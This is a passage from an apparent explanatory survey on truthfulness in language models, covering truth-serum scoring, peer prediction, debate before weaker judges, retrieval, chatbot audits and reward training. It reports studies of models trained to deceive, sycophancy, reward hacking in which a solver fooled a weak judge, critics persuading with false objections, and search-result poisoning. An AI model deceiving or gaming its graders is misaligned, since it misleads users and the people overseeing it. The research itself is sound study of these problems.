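The rule can fail if people misreport their predictions. Someone who wants an option to win could enter a falsely low prediction for it, so that its actual votes look surprising. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, discourages this by giving each person a score. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, state it in a form equivalent to

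score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ), summed over all answers j.

Here k is the answer the person gives, xⱼ is the share of people who give answer j, and yⱼ is the person's prediction of that share. The term ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and α is a positive weight.

The first part is positive if the person's answer is more common than the crowd predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If everyone predicts that 75% of people will say yes but only 65% do, a "yes" scores ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14 on the first part and a "no" scores ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. With α set to 1, the inaccurate prediction lowers each person's total score by about 0.02.

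The case for honesty rests on three assumptions:

- **A common prior.** Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide, and revises them rationally after forming an opinion. The organizer doesn't need to know what those beliefs are.
- **Informative opinions.** A person's own opinion is evidence about what others think, so people with different opinions expect different results.
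- **A large crowd.** No single answer noticeably changes the totals.

Under these assumptions, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. For example, if everyone at first considers the imaginary 60% and 90% polls equally likely, someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital should predict 78% yes votes, and someone who believes that it isn't should predict 66%. The table gives the average score that each can expect for an answer, leaving out the part for predictions.

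| What the person believes | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| Philadelphia is not the capital | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Both do better by telling the truth. People take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so those who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than those who disagree with it.

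### Peer prediction with language models

The truth serum needs a fixed list of answers and a prediction from every respondent. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related method, peer prediction, that can score long written answers without asking for predictions. Several models, called participants, answer the same question, and each round of scoring has three roles:

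- **The source** is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- **The target** is the participant whose answer has to be predicted.
- **The expert** is a separate model, which can be much weaker than the participants. It computes how probable the target's answer is, both with and without the source's answer in its prompt.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

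Suppose the target says the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. The expert gives that answer a probability of 20% before reading the source's answer and 60% after. The source earns ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If another source answers Philadelphia and this lowers the expert's probability for Harrisburg to 10%, that source earns ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. The rounds cover every combination of source, target and expert, and each participant's final score is its average score as a source.

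In the experiments, typical answers were 300–1,000 words long and included the model's reasoning. The expert also received the source's and target's answers to three earlier questions, to help it learn how their answers were related. The method assumes that a well-informed source can help an expert predict a less-informed target's answers, but not the reverse. For example, a student who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

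Qiu and colleagues give two theorems. The first assumes that all the models have a common prior. Honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. The proof relies on two facts: a participant's average score measures how much its answers reveal about the other participants' answers, and altering an answer cannot add information the participant did not have.

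Models trained on different text may not have a common prior, so the second theorem allows their priors to differ by a limited amount, provided they all come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a participant could gain only a little by lying. A lie that exploits one expert's beliefs is less likely to work on a large and varied group.

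### How well peer prediction works

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion weights. They used the answer key only to check the results.

**Restoring truthfulness.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert model that had only 135 million weights. They trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a model judge, even one with 7 billion weights.

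Three of the four copies answered honestly, so the pairs included many good answers to learn from. The result is evidence that the score can pick out honest answers from a mixed set, but it does not show whether the method would work if most of the answers were deceptive. The method also could not teach the model a fact that none of the copies had learned.

With a 7-billion-weight expert, larger versions of Llama 3.1 tended to score higher, with the 405-billion-weight version first, the 70-billion one second and the 8-billion one last. But the correlation between a model's score and its accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy, which is a serious weakness for judging a store of facts.

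**Detecting deception.** In another test, one copy of a model answered honestly and another tried to deceive. Model judges graded the answers from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5–20 times the judge's size, the judges did worse than random guessing at telling the two copies apart. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

It generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict much of the target's answer unaided, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert depends more on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a much lower score. They found a similar pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

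The results for single answers were weaker. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The score's correlation with correctness peaked at 0.19 with a 500-million-weight expert and fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-weight expert. A 7-billion-weight judge reached 0.24.

These correlations are low partly because each answer is simply right or wrong, but the negative one means that a poorly chosen expert can make the score misleading. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers, then choosing one. In practice, peer prediction therefore works best with a small answer key, and the chosen expert may do less well on questions unlike those in the key.

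### Using the truth serum against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that can identify a statement as false may still agree with it because the user does. Training on human feedback can encourage this, since people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

Mytsyk and colleagues trained against it by using the Bayesian truth serum as a reward. Their main model was SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion weights, and each true-or-false question came with a user's opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each giving an answer and predicting the percentage who would answer "true". They treated the 64 responses as a crowd and scored each one with the truth serum. The training made high-scoring responses more likely, without using the correct answers.

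The test set had 100 questions, each asked with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterward. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points. Training the same model with rewards for correct answers reduced the rate of changed answers by about as much, to 5%.

The method was less effective on the four other models, three of which showed little change on the true-or-false questions. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns on average, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers reduced the changes to 1% and used about one-eightieth of the computing power, so the truth serum is useful mainly when known answers are scarce.

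It is also unclear why the method worked. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that in a large group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one. The difference comes from the first part of the score, which depends on the answer. Yet rewarding only the second part, which depends on predictions, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score. The researchers have not tested an explanation for this. Rewarding only the first part made the model give the same answer to almost everything.

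### When everyone shares the error

All these methods reward honest reports of what people or models believe, so an error that everyone shares can still score well. If nobody in a crowd has heard of Harrisburg, almost everyone will say that Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's capital and predict that others will say so too. There is then no informed minority for the surprisingly popular rule to detect.

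The rule can even select a wrong answer when the majority is right. Suppose a false rumor spreads that the capital has moved to Pittsburgh. If 30% of people believe it and the crowd expects only 20% to believe it, the rule selects Pittsburgh. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong when the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

Peer prediction has the same weakness with coherent errors. If most participants have learned the same false rule, such as the one in Krestnikov's algebra problems, one participant's wrong answer helps the expert predict the others'. A participant that answers correctly scores well only if its answer helps the expert guess the others' mistake.

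This could explain the negative correlation for general knowledge, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspect models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics, which would also weaken the method.

Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve an error if the model's beliefs were wrong. Still, rewarding surprise may be safer than rewarding agreement. They cite a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions. They also cite a 2023 study by Goel in which surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A model that has learned both the misconception and the truth may give the truth enough probability to stand out.

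The assumption of a common prior is another weak point. Qiu and colleagues address it with their second theorem, which needs a large and varied group of models. Mytsyk and colleagues avoid the problem by taking all their responses from one model, so the responses share a prior. But they are also likely to share that model's errors. Using different models would help only if their errors were independent enough, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

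A group could also settle on giving the same answer to every question. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the answers reveal nothing and no participant could gain by being the only honest one. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem is somewhat reassuring, since the group would earn nothing this way and honesty would earn at least as much. Mytsyk and colleagues prove a similar result for groups in which every response follows the same rule.

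A model earns nothing when all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with full confidence, but earning nothing does not push it away from that state. The responses all get the same score, so training does not favor one over another. Two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs collapsed into giving one answer.

A group that always swapped "true" and "false" would be even harder to detect, because its answers would contain as much information as honest ones and earn the same reward. Mytsyk and colleagues reply that models start out mostly truthful, and that mixing honest and swapped answers earns less than consistently giving either kind, so training is unlikely to move models from honest answers to swapped ones.

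Their theorem does not cover participants who follow different rules. Qiu and colleagues tested this case with four participants. With a 7-billion-weight expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-weight expert, honest answers scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

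### Debate before a weaker judge

Someone who recognizes a common misconception may be able to explain why it is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest that rewards such explanations. Two AI models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

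Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time who hears one argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

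In a board game, a single argument proving that White can force a win within 50 moves might have to cover every possible reply by Black. In a debate over that claim, one side plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge only has to see who wins. But this works only if both sides play perfectly and the judge can recognize a win.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. OpenAI explained that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. The debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to reveal, whereas a language model arguing about history can also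 invent facts.

Later experiments tested debates in words, with mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, short debates about a long text did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Other studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That rule makes consultancy easier to beat, since the consultant often has to argue for an answer it would not have chosen.

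Debate has worked best when only the debaters could read a text containing the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than exposing bad arguments.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this debate with letting the first model argue for its solution unopposed. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, debate raised the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions by 7–16 points. It made no significant difference in the other two.

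Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first response, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

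Debate can also provide a training reward. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker judge's verdicts as the only source of reward. When the model worked alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favored the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

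The judge stayed reliable much longer with debate. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having an answer key.

This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words per response. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections.

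In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on factual claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

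Debate improved the judges' accuracy significantly, but only to about eight points above chance. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related claim the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the change was far from statistically significant.

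Model judges were more accurate at the start and improved less. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. When groups of similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of dissimilar judges. The debaters had no source text to quote, so judges had nothing to check their claims against.

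## Answering from retrieved documents

A chatbot with a search tool can give its users a source to check its claims against, which the judges in Carro and colleagues' debates lacked. When someone asks a question, the software fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This process, called retrieval, addresses two weaknesses of facts stored in weights. The model can use facts newer than its training text, and readers can follow a citation to see where an answer came from.

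### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for the population of the small town that had 24,310 people in the 2021 census.

1. **Query.** The model decides whether to search and writes the search terms. It may skip the search and answer from memory, or look up another town with the same name.
2. **Search.** A search engine ranks pages. The census page may be far down the list or missing from the index.
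3. **Selection.** The software passes a few passages to the model. It may choose the travel page that rounds the figure to 25,000, or an article with the 2011 count.
4. **Reading.** The model looks for the figure in the passages. It may take the county's population from the next row of a table.
5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply. It may leave out the year, or add a detail that none of the passages contains.
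6. **Citation.** The model links the claim to a source. The link may lead to a real page that does not give the figure.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models failed at the first two steps. They gave an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights a tool for searching Wikipedia and let it decide when to search. It used the tool for only 34–41% of the questions in three tests. In another experiment, a search program built from an ordinary model found the right passage for 84.3% of the claims in a fact-checking test, but for only 70.6% of a set of questions people typed into Google.

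Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested the reading step with 204 questions about figures that a long document did not contain. A model passed if it did not invent evidence for the missing figure. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, always passed. GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%.

### How the failures combine

Small failure rates add up over several steps. As an illustration, suppose that each of the first five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The model then finds and reports the right answer

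0.95⁵ = 77% of the time.

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the reader gets a right answer 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. If the citation is also good 95% of the time, the reader gets a right answer with a source that supports it 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, a hard test, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of questions correctly closed-book, so retrieval at these rates would be slightly less accurate than its memory. To beat 79%, each of the five steps would have to succeed more than 95.4% of the time. At 99% per step, the answer would be right 95% of the time.

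This calculation is too pessimistic, because a model that fails to get the right document may still remember the answer. If r is the chance of getting the right document, a is the accuracy with it and m is the accuracy without it, then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × m.

In the example, r is 0.95³ = 86% and a is 0.95² = 90%. The total rises to 89% when m is 79%, and is 84% when m is 49%. The formula fits real results quite well. Cohen and colleagues' ordinary model scored 86.1 when the search had found the right passage and 54.3 when it had not. For a search program that finds the passage 84.3% of the time, the formula gives 81.1, close to the 81.0 they report for the fact-checking test.

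In practice, m is probably lower than a model's usual closed-book score, because the facts a search engine misses tend to be obscure, and models remember obscure facts badly too. A wrong page may also cause a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly from memory.

Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy on simple questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that a version of GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, whereas GPT-5 scored 49% closed-book in Kalai and colleagues' tests. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so little room for improvement remains. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools also helped on Google's benchmark of factual accuracy, though Google's own model ranked first on it.

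### Trusting the sources instead of the weights

When a model answers from retrieved documents, readers can check the answer by opening the cited page. They have to take a closed-book answer on trust, because nobody can inspect the model's weights for a single fact. Correcting a retrieved page can also correct future answers, without retraining the model or altering unrelated facts.

But the reader now has to trust the page, the search engine that ranked it, and the model's reading of it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean a model's agreement with the documents it was given. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes how the company Vectara measures faithfulness in summaries, answers to questions, and text written from data, using a model judge that is given examples of errors marked by people. A perfect score would mean that the model had added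 nothing of its own, but the documents could still be false. For example, a faithful summary of a page about bixonimania would describe an invented disease.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

What a model has just read and what it learned in training both affect the probability of each next token, and the model has no separate channels for them. If the prompt contains a page giving the town's population as 24,310 but the weights favor the 2011 count, the two figures compete.

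Models often follow a retrieved document. In the 2023 tests of model editing, stating a new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. But models differ in how they weigh outside information. In the 2026 experiment with wrong hints, a hint's stated reliability had a large effect on Gemma and almost none on Qwen.

Always following the document would be a poor rule. Suppose that a document is right with probability d and the model's memory with probability m, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favor of the document are

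d(1 − m) / m(1 − d).

If a document that is right 95% of the time disagrees with a model's memory that is right 79% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of the document. But if a website that is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model that is 99% reliable on the subject, the odds are about 42 to 1 in favor of the model's memory. To choose well, a model needs a good estimate of both its own reliability and the source's, and its confidence is often a poor guide. If the page and the training text share a misconception, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

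### Checking claims against their citations

Each SimpleQA question has one short answer that a search can find. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested has to cite sources for its factual claims, from memory if it has no search tool.

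For each field except programming, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims from each of the three answers, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. GPT-5-mini judged each claim by searching for the cited source and reading the full text where necessary. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. For example, one claim cited the SimpleQA paper as evidence that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the test requires answers that do not change over time. In programming, a whole answer failed if it used an invented package or function.

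The table gives the percentage that failed. Fan and colleagues call this a hallucination rate, but it differs from the rate on AA-Omniscience. Their rate includes true statements with a wrong citation, so it does not show how many claims were false.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
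| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Web search cut the average failure rate by about 16 points for GPT-5.2 and 30 points for Claude Opus 4.5. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper's introduction gives a failure rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2.

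For the research field, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total gives the percentage of claims that cited a real source correctly but went beyond what it supported.

| Model, research papers only | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 |
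| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Search removed most of the wrong references, but for GPT-5.2 it hardly changed the percentage of claims whose cited source was real but did not support them. A reader who only checked that the linked papers existed would have missed most of GPT-5.2's failures.

Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, perhaps because of the sources it chose rather than more careful reading. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and may not have been able to read them in full.

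Mistakes by the judge, GPT-5-mini, add some uncertainty. On about 120 claims from the research field, its judgments matched those of human annotators on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the decisions on whether a source supported a claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions. Errors of this size could change the failure rates by several points but could not account for most of the unsupported claims.

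In the three fields with citations, failures became more common in later answers. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A model's earlier answers remain in its prompt, so its mistakes can influence later answers much as a retrieved document would.

### Audits of everyday chatbots

Audits of finished products test the model and its search tool together. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two news organizations in 18 countries each asked the assistants a set of 30 questions about the news. The study covered 14 languages, and the organizations gave the assistants access to their content, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. Above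 the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) reports that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of their answers.

The 45% covers other problems as well as factual errors, though some reports treated it as the share of answers with factual errors. The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions and accuracy problems in 29%. Other problems included attributing information to the wrong source.

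One answer to Deutsche Welle named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. The outdated names could have come from the model's weights or from old articles that the search returned. These two causes need different fixes, but an outside auditor usually cannot tell which one produced the error.

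Many people are unlikely to check. In a BBC survey quoted by Status-Q (2025), just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors, even though the source might have been right.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a newer audit in October 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analyzed the answers to 22 of the questions. The chatbots were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named in a mid-October TRT Haber article, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, about what appears to be the same audit. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.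 The fact-checkers graded the answers on accuracy, consistency, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current they were, and whether they helped people take part in public life.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as current, and some changed their answers from one day to another. Several also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An accurate page about the rules in England can still lead to a wrong answer for someone in Scotland. The search tool has to find a page that fits the person's situation, and the model has to account for the limits of what the page covers.

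These audits cannot be compared to measure progress because they used different questions, chatbots and standards. The BBC and EBU asked about news, while Full Fact repeated a small set of questions about life and politics in one country.

### Pages written for search tools to find

Someone may be able to get a chatbot to repeat a falsehood with a page that appears in the search results, without getting the falsehood into the training text. The page can have an effect within days.

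NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sources, tests ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on controversial news topics. In its September 2025 report, the chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. They had become more capable over that year, but more of them could also search the web. The rate may have risen because they used whatever pages they found to answer questions about recent events that they would previously have declined. The questions concern claims already known to be false, so the 35% is not an error rate for news questions in general.

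The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the material was meant for AI models. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that the network was having much effect. In the paper's small test, chatbots rarely cited the network, and when they did, it was mostly on narrow subjects with little reliable coverage. If that pattern holds more widely, publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects may protect chatbots better than trying to block every propaganda site.

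However, publishing a correction does not always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots had repeated misinformation when its staff asked about fakes and false claims then spreading online. This happened both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. The search may have missed the fact check, or the model may have given it too little weight, depending on the case.

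### Training a model to rely on its documents

If memorized facts compete with retrieved ones, developers could try to keep models from memorizing facts. Cohen and colleagues did this by replacing the names of people, places, organizations and other named things in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. A repeated name kept the same label throughout a document. The researchers left numbers and dates unchanged. They call a model trained this way a knowledgeless language model. When someone asks a question, software makes the same replacements in the question and the retrieved documents, then restores the names in the answer.

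The researchers trained pairs of models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights. Both models in a pair had the same design and training text, except that labels replaced the names in one model's copy. Because the models were trained on relatively little text, the researchers also fine-tuned them for each test. The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens.

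| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank facts, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| The same test with relevant text supplied | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| Google questions with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Trivia questions with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Fact-checking with retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Score when the search found the right passage | 86.1 | 89.4 |
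| Score when the search missed it | 54.3 | 62.7 |

Removing the names almost eliminated closed-book recall, even though the program had missed 10–13% of them. With documents, the knowledgeless model did better than the ordinary model on every test, with relative gains of 20–26% on the Google and trivia questions but only about 6% on fact-checking. It abstained on 19% of the Google questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model, and its expected calibration error was 8.3 points instead of 11.5. Other ways of altering the training text, such as hiding random words or shuffling the names, helped only slightly, so the gains do not seem to come from making the text harder to predict.

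The results with the optional search tool are harder to explain. The knowledgeless model searched for only 49% of the trivia questions, yet it scored 61.7. A model that can recall almost nothing should get nearly all the other questions wrong, so its score should be at most about 49. Either the score leaves out some questions or the model had another source of answers, and the paper does not explain which.

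The method may not carry over to large models. The largest training dataset in the study had 20 billion tokens, far fewer than leading models use. The labels also discard some useful information. For example, "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different labels, so the model has to infer from the text that both names refer to the same person.

Cohen and colleagues tested what happens when the right passage is missing, but they did not directly compare how ordinary and knowledgeless models respond to a false one. A model that relies entirely on its documents has little to check them against. If a retrieved article named the wrong chancellor, an ordinary model might recall the right one, while a knowledgeless model would process the name only as a label.

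## Training with rewards for being right

Retrieval gives a model facts from outside. Developers can also try to make the model itself more reliable by asking it questions from an answer key and rewarding it for right answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and one common version works as follows:

1. **The model answers.** It writes several answers to one question, such as where Alan Turing died. Suppose that one of four answers is Wilmslow, which is right, and the other three are Warrington.
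2. **A grader scores each answer.** The grader may be a program that compares answers with the key, another language model, or a person. Here Wilmslow gets 1 and Warrington gets 0.
3. **A program compares each score with the average.** The average is 0.25, so Wilmslow is 0.75 above it and each Warrington is 0.25 below.
4. **The training algorithm adjusts the weights.** Answers above the average become more probable, and answers below it become less probable.

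If all four answers are Warrington, they all score zero and the model doesn't change. The grader never supplies the right answer, so a reward can only make an answer more likely if the model already gives it sometimes.

Rewarding a model for correct answers could add facts to its weights, make stored facts easier to recall, or change which questions it answers. The evidence supports the last two effects but gives little reason to think that rewards add facts.

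### Better recall without new facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer short closed-book questions without writing out reasoning, rewarding only right answers. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. On questions people had typed into Google, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1, from 23% to 37% for OLMo 2, and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5. The average relative gain over four tests was about 27%. On SimpleQA, where all three models started below 6%, accuracy hardly changed.

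The models could not have learned the test facts during this training. To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew up to 256 answers to each question. The original models needed 16 or 32 tries to match what the trained models achieved in one or two, but with 256 tries the gap was much smaller. The original models could therefore already produce many of the right answers, but with low probability, like the facts that Calderon and colleagues found encoded but hard to recall. The most useful training questions were the roughly 18% that a model had failed in all 128 tries. Training on these alone produced 83% of the gain, because the model occasionally gave a right answer during training and the reward made that answer more likely.

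Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained models only on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text, then tested them on facts whose subject and answer often appeared together. Before training, the models had failed on both groups. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1% for a model with 8 billion weights and to 7.05% for one with 30 billion. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts left both models below 1%. The models might have answered a few questions correctly by luck on another try, but that would have helped both methods. After reinforcement learning, the models still missed about nine-tenths of the test facts.

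This training may partly teach models how to search their own memory. When asked what medical code 57.95 stands for, a model trained to reason may first recall the chapter, then the range of codes, then the procedure (replacing a urinary catheter). On multiple-choice questions about such codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% when it answered directly and 72% when the prompt told it to work through the hierarchy. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, scored 78% without that instruction. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

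Developers can try to add facts more directly by fine-tuning a model on questions and their answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that this can damage what the model already knows. They sorted questions by whether PaLM 2, an older Google model, ever answered them correctly, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes on other facts.

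The damage was severe when all the training facts were unfamiliar. If training stopped early, the model still got 95.6% of the questions it had reliably answered before. After 50 passes through the training set, it got 55.8%. A simple formula fitted the results of all the mixtures well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

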